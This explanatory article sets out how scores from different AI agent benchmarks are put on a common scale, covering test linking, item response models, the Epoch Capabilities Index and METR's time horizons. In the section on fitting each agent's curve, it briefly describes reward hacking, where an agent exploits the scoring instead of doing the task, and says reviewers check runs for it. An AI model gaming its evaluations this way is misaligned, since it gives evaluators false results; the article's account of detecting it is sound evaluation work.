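# Converting scores from different agent task suites onto a common capability scale

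## Why scores from different agent tests cannot be compared directly

An AI agent is an AI model combined with software, called a scaffold or harness, that lets the model use tools and take many steps on a task. Companies and researchers test agents on task suites, or benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the agent completes successfully. Dozens of suites now exist for programming, web research, office work, hacking and science, and most agents have scores on only some of them. Several research groups have therefore tried to put the scores on one scale, to compare agents that took different tests and to track progress after a suite has become too easy to measure it. The scale represents capability, which nobody observes directly, so researchers have to estimate it from the scores.

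Percentages alone do not show which of a model's results on two agent tests is more impressive. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, where an agent has to find facts that are hard to locate on the web, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a suite of business automation tasks. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already scored 90.4% on BrowseComp but only 18.1% on AutomationBench, so Astra's lower score looks like the bigger achievement. Even that is uncertain, because a suite near its ceiling has little room left to show an improvement, and a jump from 18% to 41% could come from a batch of similar tasks that were all just beyond Sol's reach.

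Suites also differ in what counts as success, who serves as the human reference, and how much computing power an agent may use. Franzen (2026) explains in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that a patch on FrontierCode 2.0 has to be good enough to merge into a real open-source project. By contrast, OpenAI's figure for OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use suite, includes partial credit. An average FrontierCode task cost $6.72 with Claude Fable 5.2 at one effort setting and $44.70 at the highest. No statistical model removes such differences by itself.

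### Three ways to connect two tests

To relate two tests, a researcher needs a link between them, often a set of test-takers who took both. If twenty models have scores on BrowseComp and on AutomationBench, the researcher can see which score on one tends to go with which score on the other. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), a chapter of the report *Uncommon Measures* on US school tests, lists the drawbacks of this design for pupils: they tire, the first test may give away answers to the second, and a long time may pass between the two. None of these problems affects a model that starts each task afresh, so shared test-takers are the natural link for AI. However, the same model often runs with different scaffolds on different suites, in which case the suites have not tested the same system.

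Two tests can also share a set of tasks, called an anchor. If one group of pupils takes test A and the anchor, and another takes test B and the anchor, the anchor results show how much the groups differ. Any remaining gap between scores on A and B comes from the tests. This works only if the anchor covers the same content as A and B. Agent suites share tasks mostly when a developer revises or trims a suite and keeps part of it. For instance, the offline version of OSWorld 2.0 that OpenAI used is a subset of the full suite.

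Researchers can link suites that share neither test-takers nor tasks by using an outside measure, such as how long the tasks take skilled people. They time people on the tasks in both suites, then describe an agent by the length of the tasks it manages. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, builds its time horizons this way. However careful the timing, the link fails if tasks that take people an hour are harder for an agent in one suite than in the other.

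School testers can also split a large group of pupils at random and give each half a different test. This design has no good counterpart for AI models, because there are only a few dozen models to test, many of them closely related, rather than thousands of pupils.

### Equating, calibration and projection

Researchers in educational measurement have faced this problem for much longer, and have named the different strengths of link between tests. Mislevy (1992), in *Linking Educational Assessments*, discussed how to report results from different tests in common terms, and warned against the belief that statistical methods can make all tests comparable. Linn (1993), in *Linking Results of Distinct Assessments*, distinguished five types of link, and argued that the inferences each type supports depend on the tests as well as the method. Of these, equating, calibration and projection (which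 Linn called prediction) matter most for agents.

Equating, the strictest way to link scores, applies to alternate forms of a single test, such as the SAT, the US college admissions test. The forms follow one blueprint, are about equally hard and reliable, and are given under the same conditions. The simplest method adjusts the mean and standard deviation of one form to match those of the other, and another method matches percentiles. In an example from the National Academies' *Coming to Terms*, part of the interim report that preceded *Uncommon Measures*, 75% of a population score 122 or less on test X and 257 or less on test Y, so the two scores are treated as equivalent. After proper equating, a test-taker should have no reason to prefer one form to the other. No two agent suites from different developers come close to meeting this standard.

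Calibration puts tests on one scale when they cover the same material but differ in length, difficulty or reliability, as a short screening test and its full version do. It is usually done with item response theory. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI fits to dozens of benchmarks, has the form of a calibration. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, avoids the term "calibration" because some specialists use it for linking tests across school grades and others for fitting item response models.

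Projection, the least demanding method, uses regression to predict a score on one test from a score on another, without assuming that the two measure the same thing. It requires test-takers who took both tests, and it works in only one direction. Suppose scores on two suites correlate at 0.8. If an agent scores two standard deviations above average on suite A, the best prediction for suite B is 1.6 standard deviations above average. But if an agent scores 1.6 standard deviations above average on B, the best prediction for A is 1.28, not 2. Each prediction shrinks towards the average, so a projection table can't be read backwards, and projected scores cluster more tightly than real ones would.

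A score on one test can stand in for a score on another only if the two tests correlate strongly. Moses gives a formula for conversions that match the tests' means and standard deviations. With a correlation of ρ, such a conversion reduces the uncertainty about the second score by a fraction 1 − √(2(1 − ρ)), compared with guessing the average for everyone. Halving the uncertainty requires a correlation of 0.875, and at 0.5 the converted score is no better than the guess. When Virginia replaced its school tests in 1997, the old and new eighth-grade mathematics tests correlated at 0.81 in a sample of 596 pupils, according to the National Research Council. That is high for two tests from different publishers, but below the 0.875 needed to halve the uncertainty.

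The largest study of what such links can do came out of a dispute over President Clinton's proposal for national school tests. Congress asked the National Research Council whether existing state and commercial tests could be put on one scale with each other and with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the federal survey of pupils' achievement. *Uncommon Measures* concluded in 1999 that a single scale for the full array of tests "is not feasible", and that linking fewer tests would not necessarily help unless they were very similar. The committee noted that a formula linking two tests can always be calculated, but if one tests reading and the other mathematics, no one can say what the resulting scores mean. Whether a link is usable also depends on its purpose. A link between North Carolina's state test and NAEP predicted statewide averages with modest error, but it needed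 corrections of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups, which made it unfit for judging individual pupils.

In the early 1970s, the Anchor Test Study linked eight commercial reading tests with reasonable accuracy. It had a million-dollar contract and involved 200,000 pupils in one phase alone. The study was obsolete by the time it came out, mainly because the tests had changed. *Comparability Across Different Assessment Systems* (2020) describes the central challenges that Mislevy set out as still unresolved.

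The conclusion about school tests does not apply unchanged to AI agents. No student's school placement depends on an agent's converted score, and a researcher who lacks a score can often run the model on the missing suite instead of converting. But web research and exploit writing differ far more than two fourth-grade reading tests do, and agent suites go out of date faster.

### The basic item response model

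Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. The version that matters here has three ingredients:

success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each agent has a capability, and each task or suite has a difficulty and a slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected success is 50%. The slope sets how fast expected success rises as capability increases past that point. School testers apply the formula to a single question, where it gives the probability of a right answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the score on a whole benchmark. The slope then reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty, so a suite that mixes very easy and very hard tasks has a shallow curve.

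In an invented example, an agent with a capability of 3.0 takes two suites, each with a slope of 2. The easier suite has a difficulty of 1.8, so the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−2.4)), or 92%. The harder one has a difficulty of 3.2, which gives 1 / (1 + e^(0.4)), or 40%. The agent's two scores are about as far apart as Astra's. If its capability rises to 3.5, the scores become 97% and 65%, so the same improvement adds five points on the easier suite and about twenty-five on the harder one.

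The formula can be inverted to estimate capability from a score: capability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope. A score of 65% on the harder suite corresponds to a capability of 3.5, which gives an expected score of 97% on the easier suite. Going from 97% to 98% on the easier suite adds 0.2 to the estimated capability, while going from 64% to 65% on the harder one adds 0.02. A few faulty tasks in a nearly solved suite can therefore change an agent's estimated capability a lot.

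The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are not known beforehand, so a computer searches for the set of values whose predictions come closest to all the available scores at once. The scores do not fix the scale's zero point or unit. The predictions stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes are halved, so a capability of 3.0 has meaning only relative to the other agents and suites on the same scale.

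### What every conversion assumes

Whatever the method, a conversion between agent suites depends on five assumptions.

- The test conditions are comparable. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, EconoTimes (2026) reports, Astra reached 62.7% with the standard harness of the foundation that runs the test, but 99.9% with an adapter for the model provider. At a slope of 2, the formula would turn that gap into more than three units of capability, six times the improvement in the example above. Benchmark names can mislead too. Astra has 53.3% on the main set of FrontierCode 1.1 and 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0, and Franzen notes that AI companies used different tasks for their results on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity suite.

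- The tests overlap enough. OpenAI's comparison has no BrowseComp score for Claude Fable 5.1 and no AutomationBench score for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and gaps of this kind are normal. If only two or three models connect one group of suites to another, an odd result from any of them shifts the whole group. Ho and colleagues left out every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks for this reason.

- One main ability lies behind the scores. On DeepSWE, a software suite, Gemini 3.8 Flash has 73.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 has 67.4%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work at a command line, Flash has 19.1% and Fable 55.8%. No single capability number can reproduce both orders if the two suites' curves both rise with capability. School tests show the same thing in a milder form: Moses reports that a conversion table between the SAT and its rival, the ACT, came out differently for women and men, largely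 because mathematics made up half of one total and a quarter of the other. Ho and colleagues grant that a single number cannot cleanly capture what models can do, and use one for simplicity.

- The curve has the right shape. The formula runs from 0% to 100%, but guessing alone earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and errors in a benchmark can hold even a perfect agent below 100%. A new, very hard suite poses a related problem. Nearly all the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where they contain little information about its middle, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of such suites.

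- The yardstick keeps its meaning. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP. The National Research Council put this down to teaching that drew closer to the state tests, which made them in effect easier for each new class, so that a link from the early years went stale. AI companies that train their models for a popular suite would cause the same drift. Human time is open to it as well, since an hour-long task has to represent the same difficulty in one suite as in another, and for next year's agents as for this year's.

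## Linking benchmarks through shared models: the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. It starts from a table with a row for each model, a column for each benchmark, and a score wherever someone has run the model on the benchmark. Most of the table is empty. An early edition, which Epoch AI described in autumn 2025, had 1,123 scores for 147 models and 39 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible scores and an average of fewer than eight per model.

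Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and takes other scores from benchmark creators and model developers. It acknowledges that developers may publish only their more flattering results, and relies on its own tests and on independent leaderboards to dilute the effect, since both include scores whether they are good or bad. It looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. It excludes any whose results do not run from 0 to 1, such as leaderboards based on users' votes.

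### Capability, difficulty and slope

Epoch AI uses the item response formula above to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the table. It compares capability to a chess player's rating and difficulty to a chess puzzle's rating. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the fit uses only scores, with no assumptions about how capability depends on a model's release date, developer or computing power. Any tendency for newer models to rank higher therefore comes from their scores.

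Slopes differ a good deal between benchmarks, even between equally difficult ones. Epoch AI's example is WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
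| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row is 2.77 divided by the slope, which is the number of ECI points the formula gives for going from 20% to 80%. Near the middle of the curve, a lead of ten percentage points corresponds to about two ECI points on ARC-AGI and about five on WeirdML. ARC-AGI, the steeper benchmark, separates models of similar capability better, but over a narrower range. A model with an ECI of 165 should score about 83% on WeirdML and about 98% on ARC-AGI, which leaves almost no room to show further improvement on ARC-AGI.

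### Linking two suites through one model

To see how the link works, suppose two agent suites each have a slope of 0.1. Model A was tested only on suite 1 and scored 73%. Model B was tested only on suite 2 and scored 40%. Model C was tested on both and scored 50% on suite 1 and 20% on suite 2.

1. C scores 50% on suite 1, so its capability equals that suite's difficulty. Any number will do for both, say 100.
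2. C scores 20% on suite 2, which puts C ln(0.2/0.8)/0.1 = −13.9 points from that suite's difficulty. Suite 2 is therefore 13.9 points harder than suite 1, at 113.9.
3. A's 73% puts it ln(0.73/0.27)/0.1 = 9.9 points above suite 1, at 109.9.
4. B's 40% puts it 4.1 points below suite 2, at 109.8.

A and B come out almost equal, although A's score is nearly twice B's and nobody has tested them on the same suite.

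This result depends entirely on C. Suppose C's developer trained it on tasks like those in suite 1, and that without this training it would have scored 40% there. C's general capability is then 95.9, not 100. Its 20% on suite 2 now implies a difficulty of 109.8 for that suite, and B falls to 105.8. A stays at 109.9 and leads B by 4.2 points. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faulty link hid a lead equal to more than three months of progress. It would also have overestimated every other model tested only on suite 2 by the same amount as B.

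The four scores cannot reveal the problem because, with the slopes known and suite 1 set at 100, the four remaining unknowns (three capabilities and one difficulty) can always be chosen to fit them exactly. A fifth score would help. If A also took suite 2, its expected score would be 40% under the original link and 50% under the corrected one. If A scored 50%, a fit that gave A and C equal weight would put suite 2's difficulty roughly halfway between the two estimates, at about 111.9. B's estimated capability would then drop by about two points without B being retested.

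Extra linking models reduce the error further. If five models connected the suites with equal weight and only C had specialised, the difficulty of suite 2 would be off by 0.8 points instead of 4.1. However, this works only if the models' particular strengths and weaknesses are unrelated, and models from one company tend to share theirs. On SWE-Bench Verified, a suite of real software bugs, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than their fit predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, where models guess where a picture was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Linking those two benchmarks mainly through Claude models would therefore make GeoBench look too hard.

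The example also assumed the slopes were known. If suite 2 had a slope of 0.2, C's scores would place suite 2 only 6.9 points above suite 1, and B's estimated capability would be 104.9, five points below A's. The scores of B and C on suite 2 are compatible with either slope. Estimating a suite's slope requires scores from several models whose capabilities differ and are already fairly well known from other benchmarks.

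### How two models fix the scale

Since the scores determine neither the zero point nor the unit, Epoch AI sets both by convention. It fits the model on a raw scale, on which the benchmark difficulties sum to zero and the slopes have a geometric mean of 1. It then converts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (raw capability − Sonnet's raw capability) / (GPT-5's raw capability − Sonnet's raw capability)

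Ho and colleagues' paper uses a different raw scale, on which the same two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, score 1.81 and 2.65. One unit on that scale is therefore worth 23.8 ECI points. OpenAI's o3, at 2.51, converts to 146.7, and the original GPT-4, at 1.60, to 125.0. Slopes shrink by the same factor, which is why ECI slopes are as small as 0.08.

ECI scores have no maximum, and GPT-5's score of 150 does not mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI says it may revisit the anchors as new models and benchmarks appear. Some calculations do not depend on the choice of unit because it cancels out. Ho and colleagues estimated that a model's capability rises by 0.168 units each time its training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and that better algorithms and data add another 0.297 units a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls by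 a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This result would be the same in ECI points. It is highly uncertain, though, as estimates from different families of Llama models ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold.

The two anchor models have no uncertainty by construction. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to the anchors and tends to widen with distance from them. In the edition of 1 September 2026, the 90% interval was 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which was almost level with GPT-5. It was 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5, and almost 18 points wide for LLaMA-7B, an early open model that scored 96.

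Errors in the anchors' estimated capabilities also affect other models' scores. Suppose new data lowered GPT-5's raw capability from 2.65 to 2.60 and changed nothing else. GPT-5 would stay at 150 because Epoch AI fixes its score there, but o3 would rise by about one point and a model at 170 by about 2.5. The anchors are only 20 points apart and the best models are now well above both, so a small revision to either anchor can noticeably change how far ahead the best models appear to be.

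### The original fit and its tests

Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed the method on 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They fixed their scale with a benchmark instead of two models, giving WinoGrande, an older test of ambiguous pronouns, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They estimated the remaining 253 values by least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, and added a mild penalty to discourage extreme values.

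The predictions were typically off by about ten percentage points. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, an error of that size near the middle of the curve shifts the estimated capability by about four ECI points. Averaging over seven benchmarks reduces this to about 1.5 points if the errors are independent, but they may not be, because Claude and Gemini models are specialised. The fit explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. It did worse on GeoBench. On Cybench, a hacking suite, most scores were too low to be informative.

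The team also tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The line fitted the data about as well, so the scores offer little evidence for the exact shape of the formula.

Changing the set of benchmarks made only a modest difference to the trend. In the main analysis, the capability of the best models grew by 0.55 units a year. When the researchers dropped benchmarks at random in 100 runs, the median growth rate was 0.54, with 95% of results between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the benchmark that anchored the scale had little effect, but adding about a hundred scores from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42.

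Ho and colleagues also tested for benchmark gaming by dividing recent benchmarks into those on which at least one of eight large AI companies had published a score and those on which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to two or three months of frontier progress at 0.55 units a year. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size, so the difference was not statistically significant. However, the comparison used only 19 benchmarks, and a published score is a crude sign of deliberate optimisation. Epoch AI now sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune more aggressively for benchmarks, in which case the index would understate how far those models trail.

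These checks all rely on benchmark scores, so the paper also compared its capability estimates with METR's time horizons, which rate an AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. The researchers fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models METR had tested, then used it to predict the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, explained 75% on their own, and the median among 18 single benchmarks was 62%. Combining benchmarks therefore usually predicted success on METR's software tasks better than using one. But the sample was small, and both measures rise with time, which by itself produces a high correlation.

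Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores because few benchmarks publish results question by question. The weight of a set of tasks therefore depends on how its creators divide it into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the index, even though the tasks and the models' answers would be the same.

### The Bayesian version

Until November 2026, Epoch AI estimated the index's uncertainty by bootstrapping. It drew random samples from the observed scores, refitted the index to each sample, and recorded how much the results varied. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) replaced bootstrapping with a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models.

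A Bayesian fit produces thousands of plausible sets of values instead of a single best one. Each set contains a capability for every model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark. Sets that fit the scores better appear more often. A model's published ECI is the average of its capability values across all the sets, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those values.

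The order of two models can be fairly certain even when their intervals overlap. If both models took the same benchmarks, their estimated capabilities are both higher in any set of estimates where those benchmarks are harder, so the difference between them hardly changes. A researcher can compare the two models directly by calculating the share of sets in which one is ahead of the other.

The new version also treats noise differently. Each benchmark has its own noise level, so a benchmark whose scores scatter widely around the curve has less pull on the estimates. Around the expected score, actual scores follow a beta distribution, a bell-like curve confined between 0 and 1, with this spread:

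standard deviation = 2 × noise × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

With a noise level of 0.1, the standard deviation is ten percentage points at an expected score of 50%, six at 90%, and about three at 98%. A score five points below expectation is therefore half a standard deviation low when the expected score is 50%, but nearly two when it is 98%. Least squares gave both misses equal weight. The change makes sense if scores vary less near 100%, but it means faulty tasks in a nearly solved benchmark can lower a strong model's estimated capability more, because the formula doesn't allow for a maximum score below 100%.

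The statistical model starts by assuming that all capability and difficulty values within wide limits are equally likely. It estimates the typical range of slopes and noise levels from the whole collection of benchmarks, which steadies the estimates for a new benchmark with few results. Capability, difficulty and slope are still hard to separate. If only a few AI models connect one group of benchmarks to the rest, raising the difficulties of that group and the capabilities of the models tested on it together barely changes the predicted scores. Epoch AI found the three quantities so strongly correlated that a standard sampling procedure needed about 12,000 draws per run.

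Epoch AI also tightened the requirement for a model to receive an ECI. Previously a model needed four scores of any value, but now at least four must lie between 0.1 and 0.9 after normalisation, where scores are most informative. The index still uses all of a qualifying model's scores, including those near 0 and 1. Rating frontier models therefore depends on a supply of hard benchmarks, since a model that scored above 0.9 on all but three of its benchmarks would have no ECI.

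### Agent tasks and model settings in the index

Ten of the 38 benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' paper are agent tasks, in the sense that a model works through many steps with tools or in a simulated environment:

- programming: SWE-Bench Verified, GSO-Bench and Terminal-Bench
- computer use and office work: OSWorld, OSUniverse and TheAgentCompany
- hacking and web research: Cybench and DeepResearch Bench
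- games: Balrog and the Factorio Learning Environment

A looser definition would also include WeirdML and Aider Polyglot, in which models revise their code after feedback, bringing the number to twelve. Most of the other benchmarks are sets of questions, the oldest from 2016. Epoch AI's *Overview* put the total at 41 benchmarks in mid-2026 but did not break them down by type. Agent tasks probably make up a larger share of a recent model's scores than of the list, because few people still run the old question sets on new models. Still, the ECI measures general performance and includes some agent tasks, so a model can gain points without getting better at long autonomous work.

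The index also describes models more than agents. Epoch AI uses a consistent set-up for the tests it runs itself, but scores from elsewhere often come from different scaffolds. Ho and colleagues left out the many scaffolds that developers have built specially for SWE-Bench Verified, because few of these systems have results on other benchmarks and a high score from one would inflate the estimate of the underlying model's capability. An agent with a scaffold tuned to its task may therefore do much better than the model's ECI suggests.

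Many models can also run at several reasoning settings that differ in how long the model works before answering. The early edition of the ECI treated each setting as a separate model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with a budget of 32,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), a gap as large as the one C's specialisation caused in the example. GPT-5 scored 150.0 at medium and 149.6 at high, even though the high setting did better on both mathematics benchmarks that Epoch AI displayed. Results on other benchmarks must have offset this advantage.

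Epoch AI now publishes one value for each model, using its best score on every benchmark. This is simpler, and closer to what the model can do at its best. But the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high, which favours models tested at many settings. The best scores may also come from different settings, so that together they match no single setting a user can choose. In the early edition, o4-mini scored 19% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at medium effort and 17% at high effort, while its 82% on a set of competition problems came from high effort.

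### Revisions and the current frontier

Epoch AI fits all the values jointly, so a new score can change the values of models that nobody has retested, as it did for B in the example. Between autumn 2025 and September 2026, Epoch AI added models and benchmarks and switched from giving one value per reasoning setting to one per model. The table compares the two editions, using the highest reasoning setting where the first edition lists several for a model.

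| Model | ECI, autumn 2025 | ECI, 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 113.6 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 140.6 | 144.4 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 147.1 |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 146.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 145.8 |

Kimi K2 rose by nearly six points, equivalent to about five months of frontier progress, and o3 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of this comes from a change in the anchor, the model whose score is set at 150. The first edition used GPT-5 at medium effort, but the edition behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used GPT-5 at high effort, and o3 already scored 146.8 in that edition. The published figures do not show how much each change contributed.

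The old values for Kimi K2 and o3 both lie outside the models' later 90% intervals, which for Kimi K2 is 137.4 to 142.4. The intervals describe uncertainty for a given set of benchmarks and rules and do not account for Epoch AI changing either, so anyone comparing two models should take both values from the same edition.

The same caution applies to the newest models. Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5 on 1 September 2026. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put the new model at 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.1 had risen to 166 by 23 October, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra shared first place.

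Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, announced in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Epoch AI's trend for earlier reasoning models had projected about 168 for that date, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174, so the score was at the top of the range. But the trend came from the September edition, and Epoch AI had switched to the Bayesian model a week before the announcement, so some of the six-point gap may be due to the new method.

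## Measuring difficulty in human working time: METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by timing skilled people on it, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index infers difficulty from models' scores. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 (2019) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). GPT-2 would score zero on a suite hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would score close to 100% on a suite easy enough for GPT-2. Human working time covers the whole range of tasks, from a few seconds to 30 hours.

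### Merging three suites

TH1, the first version of the task collection, has 170 tasks from three suites. In January 2026, METR replaced it with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks from the same suites.

| Suite | Tasks | Human time | Number in TH1 | Number in TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | single steps of software work | 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | varied software tasks | 1 minute to 30 hours | 97 | 157 |
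| RE-Bench | machine-learning research engineering | 8 hours each | 7 | 5 |

Picking out the shell script from four file names, one of the easiest tasks, takes a person about three seconds. Finding a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes nearly an hour. In one eight-hour task, the agent has to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, aiming to make it thirty times faster.

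Human times link the three suites, but the suites also need a common definition of success, since some tasks have a continuous score. Kwa and colleagues turned every result into a pass or a fail. An agent passes an HCAST task with a continuous score if it reaches the target that the human testers were aiming for. It passes a RE-Bench task if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. The eight hours assigned to a RE-Bench task are therefore a fixed working period, while the human time for an HCAST task is how long people took to reach the target.

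Success rates jump at the border between SWAA tasks, which all take less than a minute, and HCAST tasks, which take longer, and a smooth curve cannot reproduce that jump. This matters little for the results, because leaving out the SWAA tasks changes time horizons by less than 10%, according to METR's March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions. SWAA is mainly useful for measuring models from before 2023, which fail almost all longer tasks.

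### Timing people

The human testers are professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The testers succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts on SWAA, but in only 286 of 558 on the other two suites.

A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one tester needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. The geometric mean suits a scale on which every doubling of length is an equal step, and one very slow tester distorts it less than the ordinary average. However, this estimate of human time ignores failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*,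 found that accounting for them raises horizons by 28% to 47%, but that the speed of the trend barely depends on such choices.

If nobody completed a task, or nobody tried, a researcher estimates its human time, sometimes after consulting an expert. TH1 had 21 such tasks, all in HCAST. For some tasks, METR instead uses the time someone took on the task while checking its quality.

Testers get the same instructions as the agents and start with no knowledge of the project. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knows the project would often be much faster. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A two-hour horizon might therefore correspond to less than half an hour of a maintainer's work.

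### Fitting a curve to each agent

Each agent attempts every task several times, originally eight and later six. Reviewers at METR check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and change the result where necessary. They also check whether the agent had a large enough budget of tokens. A computer then fits a curve to the agent's results:

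success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (log(horizon) − log(human time))))

This is the item response formula again, with log(horizon) as the capability and log(human time) as the difficulty. Unlike in the ECI, the difficulties come from human working times, and each agent has its own slope instead of each benchmark. The fitted horizon and slope are the values that make the agent's observed successes and failures most likely.

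It does this for each agent separately, so testing a new model cannot change an old model's horizon, although it can change an old model's ECI. Revising the tasks or their human times can still change the horizon.

Many tasks are variants of one another. TH1.1's tasks belong to about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks, and an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the rest. To limit the influence of large families, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

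METR estimates uncertainty by bootstrapping, as Epoch AI did until November 2026, but it samples in three stages: task families, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks. The resulting 95% interval shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite, but it leaves out errors in the human times and in the shape of the curve. If the suite's two-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI, every agent's horizon will be too long. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon.

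### A worked example

Suppose an agent succeeds in 77% of its attempts at 30-minute tasks and 23% of its attempts at 8-hour (480-minute) tasks. With only two task lengths, we can fit the curve by hand.

1. Convert the success rates to log-odds, which the formula makes a straight line in log(human time): ln(0.77/0.23) = 1.21 and ln(0.23/0.77) = −1.21.
2. The 50% horizon is where the log-odds are zero. This is halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale, so the horizon is √(30 × 480) = 120 minutes.
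3. The log-odds fall by 2.42 while the natural logarithm of the human time rises by ln(480/30) = 2.77, which gives a slope of 2.42/2.77 = 0.87.
4. The 80% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts 80% success: 120 × (1/4)^(1/0.87) = 24 minutes.

The last step is a case of a general formula from METR's March note, which gives the horizon for any success rate p:

p-horizon = 50% horizon × (1/p − 1)^(1/slope)

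The slope in this formula is the change in log-odds per unit of natural logarithm, which means each time the task's length grows by a factor of 2.72. Kwa and colleagues write the curve without specifying the base of the logarithm, and a slope is sometimes easier to understand per doubling of task length. From 30 to 480 minutes is four doublings, so the example's slope per doubling is 2.42/4 = 0.60. Dividing this by ln 2, or 0.693, converts it to the unit the formula needs. Using 0.60 directly would give an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, half the correct value, but would not change the 50% horizon.

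### Horizons at 50% and 80%

In Kwa and colleagues' results, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Under the formula, this ratio equals 4^(1/slope), so the slopes must have been between about 0.77 and 1. The two horizons grew at almost the same rate, with the 80% horizon doubling every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days.

The order of two agents can change with the success rate used, because their slopes differ. An agent with a 50% horizon of three hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of 18 minutes. It ranks above the agent in the example at 50% but below it at 80%.

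The formula also gives a 99% horizon, which would be 37 seconds for the agent in the example, but METR does not report such figures. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and accurate human times are harder to obtain for those. A few broken tasks could also change the result a lot.

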